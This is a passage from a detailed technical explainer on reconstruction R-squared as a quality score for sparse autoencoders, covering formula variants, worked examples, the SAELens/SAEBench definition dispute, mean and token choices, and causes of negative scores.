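# Reconstruction R-squared as a measure of sparse autoencoder quality

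## What a sparse autoencoder does and what R² measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It approximates each vector of activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers study these directions in the hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. Reconstruction R-squared (R²) measures how closely the sums match the original vectors. It is the share of the variance in the original vectors that the sums preserve, and it equals 1 when every sum matches exactly.

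The method spread through language-model research after *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, appeared within weeks of each other in 2023. R² is still a standard score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) lists it as one of the two main ways researchers evaluate SAEs. The other is measuring how much deleting a single learned direction damages the model.

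### Activations, and why researchers take them apart

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. An image model can instead have a vector for each patch of the image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, works with 768 numbers per patch. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers often take activations from this stream. They also take them from the two kinds of component that add to it: attention modules, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately.

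Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but they are hard to interpret by looking for what makes each coordinate, or neuron, large. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the activation of one neuron "can mean different things in different contexts". In a small language model, for example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

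The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can store more features than it has neurons if few of them are present at once. Each feature is then a direction involving many neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

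Decomposition also requires an activation to be approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts are represented this way, and substantial evidence against the claim that all are. Where the hypothesis holds, researchers could in principle recover the parts of an activation. One ambitious reason to do so, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is that a complete list of a model's features might support a guarantee that the model will not deceive its users.

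### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector f(x), most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns f(x) back into an approximation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of f(x) is the value of one latent, and each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses the word "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the "features" that the model itself may contain. The distinction matters because an SAE can have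 a latent that matches no feature.

An SAE normally has many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. With so many directions, many different combinations can produce the same activation, and finding the sparsest one exactly is intractable. Older dictionary-learning methods run a separate search for every vector, whereas an SAE's encoder makes an estimate in a single pass. This takes less compute, and Bricken and colleagues also consider it an advantage because a stronger search might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

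Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the original design the loss has two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the second term, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero and makes the copy worse.

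Later designs changed how the SAE reaches sparsity. Four are common:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and relies on the λ term above to push down the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values for each activation, sets all others to zero and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, so that some activations get more than k latents and others fewer.
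- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

The L1 penalty penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as its being active, so training shrinks the values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, note that this harms reconstruction. An SAE can therefore activate suitable latents and still have a low R² because their values are all too small. Barez and colleagues warn that comparisons with L1-trained SAEs partly reflect this shrinkage and not only the quality of the learned directions.

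### The formula and a worked example

R² compares the SAE's error with the error of a very crude rival, one that answers every input with the average activation μ:

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

Both sums run over all the activations in an evaluation set. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses this exact formula and calls it the coefficient of determination, the statistical name for R². The fraction after the minus sign is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so R² = 1 − FVU. R² is also called explained variance, as in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Gao and colleagues report a normalised squared error, which also divides by the error of always predicting the mean. Papers differ in which mean they use and whether they sum before or after dividing.

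Suppose that activations have two dimensions and that an SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and TopK with k = 1 keeps the largest. Four activations, whose mean is (3, 4), give this:

| Activation x | Active latent and its value | Copy x̂ | ‖x − x̂‖² | ‖x − μ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
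| (5, 1) | first, 5 | (5, 0) | 1 | 13 |
| (1, 5) | second, 5 | (0, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| (6, 8) | third, 10 | (6, 8) | 0 | 25 |
| (0, 2) | second, 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 13 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 56 |

The FVU is 2/56, or about 0.036, and R² is about 0.964. If the SAE had returned the mean, (3, 4), every time, its error would have been 56 and R² would have been 0. If it had returned (0, 0) every time, its error would have been 156 and R² about −1.79. A negative R² means that the copies have a larger total squared error than the mean does.

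If shrinkage made every latent value in the same example a fifth too small, the SAE would still activate the same latents, with the same directions, on the same inputs. But the summed error would rise from 2 to 8.16, and R² would fall to about 0.85.

An R² of 0.9 means that the SAE's summed squared reconstruction error is a tenth of the activations' summed squared distance from their mean. It does not mean that the SAE has found 90% of the features or that it reconstructs 90% of the activations correctly.

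### Why researchers divide by the variance

For a fixed set of activations, the denominator is the same for every SAE, so the SAE with the lowest squared error also has the highest R². Dividing by the denominator matters when comparing results on different activations. If we multiply every activation and every copy in the table by 10, the squared error goes from 2 to 200 and the squared distance from the mean goes from 56 to 5,600, but R² stays at 0.964.

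Real activations differ in scale by far more than that. Lieberum and colleagues report that the typical size of activations varies by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites of Google's Gemma 2 models, so they rescale each set before training to reuse the same settings. A raw error of 200 could be excellent at one layer and terrible at another. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* cites this dependence on scale as its reason for using explained variance as the main measure of reconstruction, and reports 0.9978 on test images. *FineScope* (2025) trains its SAE to minimise the FVU directly, so that the weights on the other loss terms transfer better between layers.

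R² is guaranteed to stay the same only when every coordinate is scaled by the same factor. If a few coordinates grow and the rest stay the same, those coordinates contribute more to both sums of squares and count for more in the score.

### L0 and the sparsity–fidelity curve

R² can be raised just by increasing L0, the average number of latents active per input, which was 1 in the worked example. If the encoder can use two latents where one is not enough, it can write (5, 1) exactly as 5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). All four copies are then reconstructed without error, R² reaches 1, and L0 rises to 1.5. This improvement is not evidence that the directions are good, because any two directions that do not lie on the same line can reconstruct every point of a plane if their weights can take any value. Gao and colleagues note more generally that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active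 latents approaches the number of dimensions.

For that reason, researchers consider R² together with L0, usually by plotting a curve. They fix the type of SAE and the number of latents, then train several SAEs on the same activations, each with a different λ or k. Each trained SAE gives one point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and R², or another measure of fidelity, on the vertical. Lieberum and colleagues computed their points on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. R² normally rises with L0. A better method has a higher curve, which means that it reconstructs the activations more accurately at the same L0, or reaches the same R² with fewer active latents. On a plot of FVU, the lower curve is better.

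For a fair comparison, the SAEs need the same number of latents and the same L0. Gao and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Matching L0 is simple for TopK but awkward for methods that set it only indirectly through a penalty. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise an earlier comparison that used the nearest available JumpReLU SAEs, even though their sparsity clearly differed from that of the SAEs they were compared with. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, advise training each method at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, because many other scores also vary with L0.

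Curves of this kind have guided much of the work on SAE design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at any given L0. Bussmann and colleagues later found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, though, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

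R² can also stay nearly flat as L0 rises. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling the target had little effect on variance explained, averaged over layers, but replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions generally harmed its predictions less at the higher target. In that range, R² would have been a poor guide to how many active latents to allow.

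### A close copy and a meaningful one

Shu and colleagues class reconstruction scores and L0 as structural metrics, which measure how well an SAE does what it was trained to do. These metrics matter because an SAE that reconstructs poorly has left out part of what the network represents, and studying its latents can't recover that part. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly call the sparsity–fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient".

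An SAE can have a perfect R² and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues imagine one with infinitely many latents, spread so densely that one of them lies on every possible activation. Its L0 and R² are both 1, the best possible combination of sparsity and reconstruction, but it only assigns each activation its own latent. A milder version of this problem can occur in ordinary training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with known features in which SAEs that mixed several features into one latent reconstructed activations more accurately than an SAE built from the correct features. A perfect R² on real activations would also be suspicious because the SAE would probably have fitted noise (*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, 2026).

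Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether their SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. They settled for a mixture of reconstruction error, statistics on how often latents fire, tests on toy models and reading the latents by hand. They wanted to be able to say when each latent is active and what it then does to the rest of the network. R² measures how closely the SAE's reconstruction matches the original activations, which provides neither piece of information. People who train SAEs mostly want to know whether the latents mean anything, so the value of R² as a measure of quality depends on how well it indicates this.

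## Choosing the formula, the mean and the tokens

One SAE can have several R² values on the same text, depending on how a researcher averages the errors, what point they measure the variance from, and which tokens they include. Papers often report "explained variance" without giving these details, even though some of these choices change the score a great deal.

### Three ways to average the errors

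Researchers use three formulas that each divide a squared error by a squared distance from the mean, but differ in what they sum before dividing. Here n runs over the N tokens in the evaluation set, and i runs over the d dimensions of an activation.

- Pooled: R² = 1 − Σₙ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ‖xₙ − μ‖²
- Per-token: R² = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ [ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖² ]
- Per-dimension: R² = 1 − (1/d) Σᵢ [ Σₙ(xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)² / Σₙ(xₙᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

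The pooled formula is the one from the worked example in the previous section, and *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a change to how SAEs learn, prints it in full. Four tokens are enough to show how far it can differ from the per-token formula:

| Token | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error | Error ÷ distance | Weight in pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 48.8% |
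| 2 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 48.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% |

The errors sum to 13.5 and the distances to 205, so pooled R² is 1 − 13.5/205, or 0.934. The four ratios average 0.525, so per-token R² is 0.475.

Pooled R² is also an average of the ratios, but it weights each token by its squared distance from the mean. Tokens 1 and 2 together therefore have almost 98% of the weight, so the SAE could fail completely on token 4 with little effect on the score. The per-token formula gives every token a weight of 25%.

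The choice of formula can also change which SAE scores higher. Suppose a second SAE has squared errors of 8, 8, 2 and 0.5 on the same tokens. Its pooled R² is 0.910, worse than the first SAE's 0.934, but its per-token R² is 0.710, much better than the first SAE's 0.475. The second SAE reconstructs the tokens far from the mean less accurately and the token nearest the mean more accurately.

With the per-token formula, one token very close to the mean could determine the average for a whole evaluation set. If token 4 had a squared distance of 0.01 instead of 1, its ratio would be 150 and per-token R² would be about −37, while pooled R² would still be 0.934.

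The per-dimension formula gives every coordinate the same weight, however little it varies. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the SAE's errors on them are also uncorrelated, with mean squared errors of 1 and 0.5. Pooled R² is 1 − 1.5/101, or 0.985. The separate scores are 0.99 and 0.5, so per-dimension R² is 0.745. Equal weighting stops a few very large coordinates from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend on the axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a variance of 50.5 and a mean squared error of 0.75. Per-dimension R² rises to 0.985, although the SAE has not changed. Rotation does not affect pooled or per-token R², because it preserves lengths and distances.

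*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes a variance for each dimension, but its formula is still pooled because it sums these variances before dividing, so large coordinates count for more. Its numerator contains the variance of the error, Var(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), instead of the mean squared error. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) also uses the error variance, defining the FVU as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), but this notation does not specify whether to sum over dimensions before or after dividing.

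Taking the variance of the error removes any constant part of it, so displacing every copy by the same vector would not change an SAE's score. In the previous section's example, an SAE that returned (0, 0) for every activation had a pooled R² of about −1.79. With the variance of the error in the numerator, it would score 0, the same as an SAE that returned the mean. The score of the SAE that did reconstruct the activations would rise only from 0.964 to 0.973. A well-trained SAE should have little constant error, because its decoder has an offset that can correct it. But this score cannot be used to check that, and a constant displacement could still affect the model when the copies replace the original activations.

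### The dispute over SAELens and SAEBench

In 2025 Stefan Heimersheim, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on the forum LessWrong that people were using different definitions of explained variance. He said that two widely used tools, SAELens (a library for training and analysing SAEs) and SAEBench (the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues), computed the per-token form. He considered the pooled form the sensible one. He and a colleague could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token form corresponds to, though he said it gives more weight to samples near the mean.

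One reader replied that the per-token form was surely a bug, since the result is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. Another pointed to a line in SAELens that appeared to sum the errors and the distances separately, as the pooled form requires. Heimersheim answered that this sum ran over the dimensions of each vector, and that the code then computed one ratio per token and averaged the ratios. His impression was that people treated the two forms as alternative definitions rather than regarding one as a mistake.

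The objection to the name seems right. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes SAEBench's measure as the "fraction of variance in the original activations preserved by SAE reconstruction", which is what most readers would take "explained variance" to mean. That description fits pooled R² but not an average of per-token ratios. In the four-token example, the SAE preserves 93% of the variance, a figure that can't be worked out from the average of 0.475. The average is a legitimate measure of relative error on individual tokens, and would cause little confusion under another name.

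Heimersheim discovered the difference through his own error. He had compared SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of one of several thousand clusters. He computed the clustering scores with the pooled form. The SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAEs and their evaluation results, and used the per-token form. In this mixed comparison, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

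After Heimersheim corrected his calculations and used the pooled form throughout, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance, comparable to the basic SAEs but below the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. In his logs, the correction lowered the value for 4,096 clusters from 0.804 to 0.720 at layer 4 and from 0.889 to 0.857 at layer 3. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean, but reported that this barely affected the results and that the mismatched definitions mattered much more. He concluded that the results, which had initially looked like a serious embarrassment for SAEs, were evidence neither for nor against them.

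The mismatch matters less when every score comes from the same code. Heimersheim plotted both versions of the FVU for a set of SAEs and found them approximately proportional at each of two layers, so SAEs at the same layer would rank in much the same order under either formula. He explains that the weighting makes little difference if an SAE performs no better or worse, relative to distance, on tokens near the mean than on tokens far from it. The two SAEs in the example above were chosen to violate that condition. The ratio between the two versions also differed between layers, so no single factor can convert old scores into new ones at every layer.

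Many published scores depend on how these tools compute the number. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Heimersheim said that he was in touch with its authors about changing the code or offering both formulas, and that SAELens would probably need the same change. Readers therefore need a library's version as well as its name to identify the formula. According to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a separate branch, "stable_paper_version", reproduces all the results in the original paper and will not change. Someone comparing a new SAE with those results should score it with that branch, or rescore the old SAEs with the new code. To find out which formula an installed version uses, users can run its scoring lines on four vectors with the distances and errors in the table above. The pooled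 formula gives 0.934, and the per-token formula gives 0.475.

### Leaving out the mean

Some papers divide by Σ‖x‖², the summed squared length of the activations, instead of their summed squared distance from the mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, do this when they check how well published SAEs reconstruct the activations of five language models. They call the result explained variance because that is customary, but describe it as the fraction of the activations' squared norm that the SAE recovers.

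The difference depends on how far the average activation lies from zero. Let γ be the length of the mean divided by the size of the spread, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The average squared length of an activation is then ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². If an SAE returns μ every time, its average squared error is ‖σ‖², so without the mean in the denominator it scores

1 − ‖σ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²)

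With the mean in place, the same useless SAE scores 0. More generally, leaving out the mean divides the FVU of any SAE by 1 + γ²:

| γ | Score of a constant prediction without the mean | Score without the mean when pooled R² is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports γ for 454 combinations of model and layer across language, vision, protein and genomic models. It was below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In layers with a high γ, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from token to token. An SAE could score 0.996 on a layer with a γ of 15 by learning only those constants.

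Simon and colleagues computed these values of γ from activations they had first normalised token by token with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then divides by their standard deviation. They did this because activations can differ greatly in overall size between tokens, especially in vision models, and those differences enlarge ‖σ‖ and make the raw γ smaller. Converting a score for raw activations therefore requires a γ computed from the raw activations instead of the 0.996 figure.

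Simon and colleagues studied why some SAEs have many latents that never fire. With identical settings, almost none of the latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. A large mean keeps many latents below zero at the start of training, and they recover only as the SAE's offset slowly moves towards the mean. During that period, a score that doesn't subtract the mean could be very misleading. At γ = 15, an SAE that returned all zeros would score 0, and once its offset reached the mean it would score 0.996 without using any latents. Pooled R² would rise from −225 to 0, correctly indicating that the SAE does not yet explain any of the variation in the activations.

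Cagnetta and Acevedo report scores above 0.7 at every layer and above 0.8 at most layers. A score of 0.8 computed without subtracting the mean would correspond to a pooled R² of 0.6 at a layer where γ was 1, and to 0 where γ was 2. Their scores therefore can't be compared with pooled ones without the value of γ for each layer. If researchers subtract the mean from the activations beforehand, as Simon and colleagues recommend for layers with a high γ, the two denominators are identical and the scores can be compared directly.

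### Which mean to subtract

If the denominator includes a mean, the evaluator must also choose which data to compute it from. The usual choices are the training set, the whole evaluation set and each evaluation batch.

The evaluation set's own mean, μ, always gives the smallest denominator. Using any other mean, m, adds N‖μ − m‖² to the denominator and so raises the score. In the previous section's example, the activations have a mean of (3, 4) and the denominator is 56. If the training data had a mean of (2, 2), the denominator would be 76 and R² would rise from 0.964 to 0.974. The argument for the training mean is that it is a fairer baseline, since it can be computed without the evaluation data. But it also inflates the score on unfamiliar text, because the denominator grows as the new activations move further from the training mean. The evaluation mean avoids this and gives the variance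 in the ordinary sense, so it is the better default. The two means should be nearly the same when the evaluation set is large and resembles the training text.

Batch means are harder to defend. Evaluation code normally processes tokens in batches, so it is convenient to compute a mean and an R² for each batch and average the results. For a batch of B unrelated tokens, using the batch mean multiplies the expected denominator by (B − 1)/B, a negligible change for a few thousand tokens. But tokens from the same document are related. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the activations in a sequence share a component that is constant across positions and grows larger in deeper layers. If a batch contains only one or a few documents, subtracting its mean removes much of that component. The denominator then leaves out real differences between documents, especially in deeper layers, which could make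 the SAEs there look worse than they are.

The code can save memory without using batch means by keeping four running totals: the number of tokens N, the sum of the activations, the sum of their squared lengths, and the sum of the squared errors. The denominator is Σ‖x‖² − ‖Σx‖²/N, which in the example is 156 − 400/4 = 56, as before. The totals need high numerical precision because at γ = 15 the subtraction cancels 99.6% of Σ‖x‖², and the 16-bit formats in which models often run hold only two or three significant digits.

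### Which tokens and which text

Each token affects pooled R² in proportion to its squared distance from the mean, so a few tokens far from the mean can determine the result. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that the first token of every sample has an activation ten to a hundred times longer than an ordinary token's. Suppose 999 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.2, and one token has a squared distance of 2,500. Pooled R² is 0.8 without that token. Including it changes pooled R² to 0.936 if the SAE's squared error on it is 25, or to 0.371 if the error is 2,000. Per-token R² stays within about 0.001 of 0.8 in both cases, which is an advantage of that formula.

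Most remedies leave out some tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues do with padding and with start and end markers. Cagnetta and Acevedo discard the start-of-text position where there is one, then any token whose activation has a squared length more than 20 times the layer's median. This rule also catches large activations later in a text, such as those a digit sometimes produces in Qwen3-8B. The rule removes fewer than 1% of tokens in every model they tested, though at some layers of Qwen3-8B those tokens accounted for almost all of the reconstruction error.

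Excluding such tokens makes sense when measuring how well the SAE reconstructs ordinary text. But the model still computes with them, so it is best to report R² both with and without them. It is also best to recompute the mean after removing them, since a few very large vectors can shift it.

The reason for excluding padding tokens is different. They are filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long, and they carry no information about how the model represents language. If the code includes them by mistake, the score depends partly on how much the texts vary in length.

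The length of the texts also matters if first tokens are included. The first token makes up about 0.8% of the data in Heimersheim's 128-token passages, and would make up about 0.1% in the 1,024-token sequences of Lieberum and colleagues. Two researchers could therefore use the same SAE, formula and corpus and get different values because they cut the text into pieces of different lengths.

The evaluation should use text on which the SAE did not train, because an SAE can fit peculiarities of its training data. *Aligned Training* goes further and uses a different corpus, training on 50 million tokens from The Pile, a large mixed collection, and evaluating on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The resulting score reflects both how well the SAE reconstructs new text and how well it copes with a change in the type of text. Cagnetta and Acevedo, however, found nearly the same values when they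 evaluated the same SAEs on The Pile and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. That is reassuring for general English prose, but less so for an SAE trained on prose and evaluated on computer code.

### Scoring before or after normalisation

Researchers often rescale activations before training and can then compute R² on either the rescaled vectors or the originals. The choice changes what the score measures unless they divide the whole dataset by a single number.

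Dividing each token's activation by its norm removes most of the extra weight that large activations have in pooled R². An SAE that reconstructs a few very large activations badly can therefore score much higher after this step. To return to the original scale, the code multiplies each reconstruction by the stored norm. The SAE's latents never had to encode this norm, so a score on the original scale gives the SAE credit for information that bypassed it.

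Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates a variance of 1. Pooled R² on the rescaled activations equals the per-dimension R² of the original activations. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, this step alone would lower pooled R² from 0.985 to 0.745. Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates, so every direction in activation space has equal variance. An SAE that captured only the few directions with most of the variance could score well on the original activations and badly on the whitened ones.

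Scores on the original activations are easier to compare between papers because they do not depend on each paper's preprocessing. They also measure reconstruction of the activations that the rest of the network receives. Scores on normalised activations are closer to what the SAE was trained to optimise, so they are more useful for diagnosing a training run.

### What to print next to the score

A reader can reproduce an R² value if the paper states all of these choices, and one line is usually enough. For an imaginary SAE it might read:

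> The pooled R² is 0.87 at L0 = 64, centred on the evaluation-set mean. We used 2,048 held-out OpenWebText sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, and did not filter by activation size. We undid normalisation and scored on the original activations, using SAEBench [exact version of the code].

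## Negative scores and what clipping does to a comparison

R² can be negative under any of these formulas, so anyone who plots or averages the scores has to decide how to handle negative values. One option is clipping, which replaces every negative score with zero. Clipping can change which SAE ranks higher, and it treats a badly scaled reconstruction the same as one unrelated to the activations.

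### How R² falls below zero

R² is negative exactly when FVU is above 1, which *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes can happen. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) points out that the error can grow without limit, so R² has a maximum of 1 but no minimum.

Suppose that an SAE gets every direction from the mean right but multiplies every distance from the mean by c:

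x̂ = μ + c(x − μ)

The error is then (1 − c)(x − μ). Each squared error is (1 − c)² times the squared distance from the mean, so

R² = 1 − (1 − c)²

If an SAE's reconstruction multiplies each activation's distance from the mean by c, the score is 1 when c = 1, 0 when c = 0 or c = 2, and −3 when c = 3. At c = 3 the SAE has lost no information, because dividing each reconstruction's distance from the mean by 3 would recover the activation exactly.

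A constant offset has a similar effect. If x̂ = x + b for every activation, then

R² = 1 − ‖b‖² / V

where V is the variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. The same offset takes ‖b‖²/V off the score of any SAE whose errors average to zero. In the first worked example, an SAE that returned (0, 0) for every activation scored −1.79. Its output is the mean prediction displaced by (−3, −4), so ‖b‖² is 25, V is 56/4 = 14, and the score is 0 − 25/14. *Diversity by Design* (2025), which is about models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, contains a similar derivation. It shows that a constant prediction that misses the mean gets a negative R².

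Both cases follow from a more general formula. Let s be the spread of the copies divided by the spread of the activations, ρ the correlation between the two over all tokens and dimensions, and b the difference between their means. Then

R² = 2ρs − s² − ‖b‖² / V

Three very different faults can produce the same score:

| Fault in the copies | s | ρ | ‖b‖²/V | R² | R² after correcting scale and offset |
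|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times too spread out | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Displaced by twice the activations' spread | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the activations, and too spread out | 1.73 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The last column is ρ², the highest score achievable with one scale factor and one offset, and it is never negative. Computing ρ² alongside a negative R² is therefore an easy way to check whether the SAE has a simple fault. Anyone who reports the corrected score as a result should fit the scale and offset on separate data.

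### Common causes

An SAE often scores below zero on a model it was not trained on. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested SAEs across nine versions of Pythia-70M that differ only in random seed. An SAE trained on one version averaged an R² between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, depending on the layer, and every score from the output of layer 2 onwards was negative. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best lined up each pair of models. With the rotated activations as input, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

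The same thing can happen within one training run. McCann trained an SAE on layer 3 of a Pythia model at step 3,000, where it scored 0.907. The same SAE scored −0.86 on the finished model, at step 143,000, and a rotation raised the score to 0.73. A scale factor and an offset could not have produced this improvement, so a low ρ² does not prove that the information is missing.

The rotated scores are weaker evidence that the models share features. In a much smaller model, McCann found that SAEs scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that only matches the overall shape of two sets of activations could therefore restore most of the score. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's values on two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation corrected most of the reconstruction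 error, but many latents still activated on different tokens in the two models.

Reading activations from the wrong layer is another common mistake, but it does not always lead to a negative score, so even a high score does not show that the SAE received the right activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version. At the correct position, after block 27, the average R² was 0.50. An earlier check mistakenly used activations from after block 23 and got 0.82. The software's stored activations were also misleading at the last position, because the model had already normalised them.

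SAEs can also reconstruct activations poorly on text unlike their training data. On GPT-2 Small, the reconstruction error of SAEs trained on 128-token passages rises sharply after position 128, especially in the early layers. But *SAEPO* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on educational web pages kept an average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions of 0.957 on mathematics and 0.952 on code. After reinforcement learning had changed the model, the figures were still between 0.93 and 0.95.

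R² can be negative even when cosine similarity is high. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a reconstruction that points in the same direction as the activation but is three times as long has a cosine of 1. A large mean also raises cosine similarity. If every reconstruction has a cosine of 0.95 and the best possible length, the squared error is 9.75% of the activations' squared length. The FVU is then 0.0975 × (1 + γ²), where γ is the length of the mean divided by the spread. R² would be about 0.90 with γ near 0, but −0.66 with γ = 4.

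Normalisation mistakes lower R² most in layers with a large γ. If someone subtracts the mean before training and forgets to add it back before scoring, an otherwise perfect SAE scores 1 − γ², which is −3 at γ = 2 and −224 at γ = 15. If the code instead multiplies each whole reconstruction by c, the same SAE scores 1 − (1 − c)²(1 + γ²). At γ = 2, halving every reconstruction gives an R² of −0.25.

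Differences in scale can also spoil training. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one set of latents for four language models whose typical activation lengths differed by up to three orders of magnitude. They encoded text with one model and used the latent values to reconstruct another model's activations. The average R² was 0.602 with a rescaling step for each token and 0.545 with one learned scale factor per model. Without any rescaling it was −42.1, and the models' reconstructions of their own activations, which never needed rescaling, also scored below zero on average. The mismatch had probably damaged what the SAE learned, so correcting the scale afterwards might not have brought the score back to 0.6.

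A negative score can also come from using only some of an SAE's latents, even when they are part of a good reconstruction. Ognev and colleagues selected 128 latents per token for each of the four models, then removed those selected for all four. The score fell from 0.821 to −8.247 for Google's Gemma 3 and from 0.795 to 0.032 for OLMo 2.

### A comparison with large negative scores

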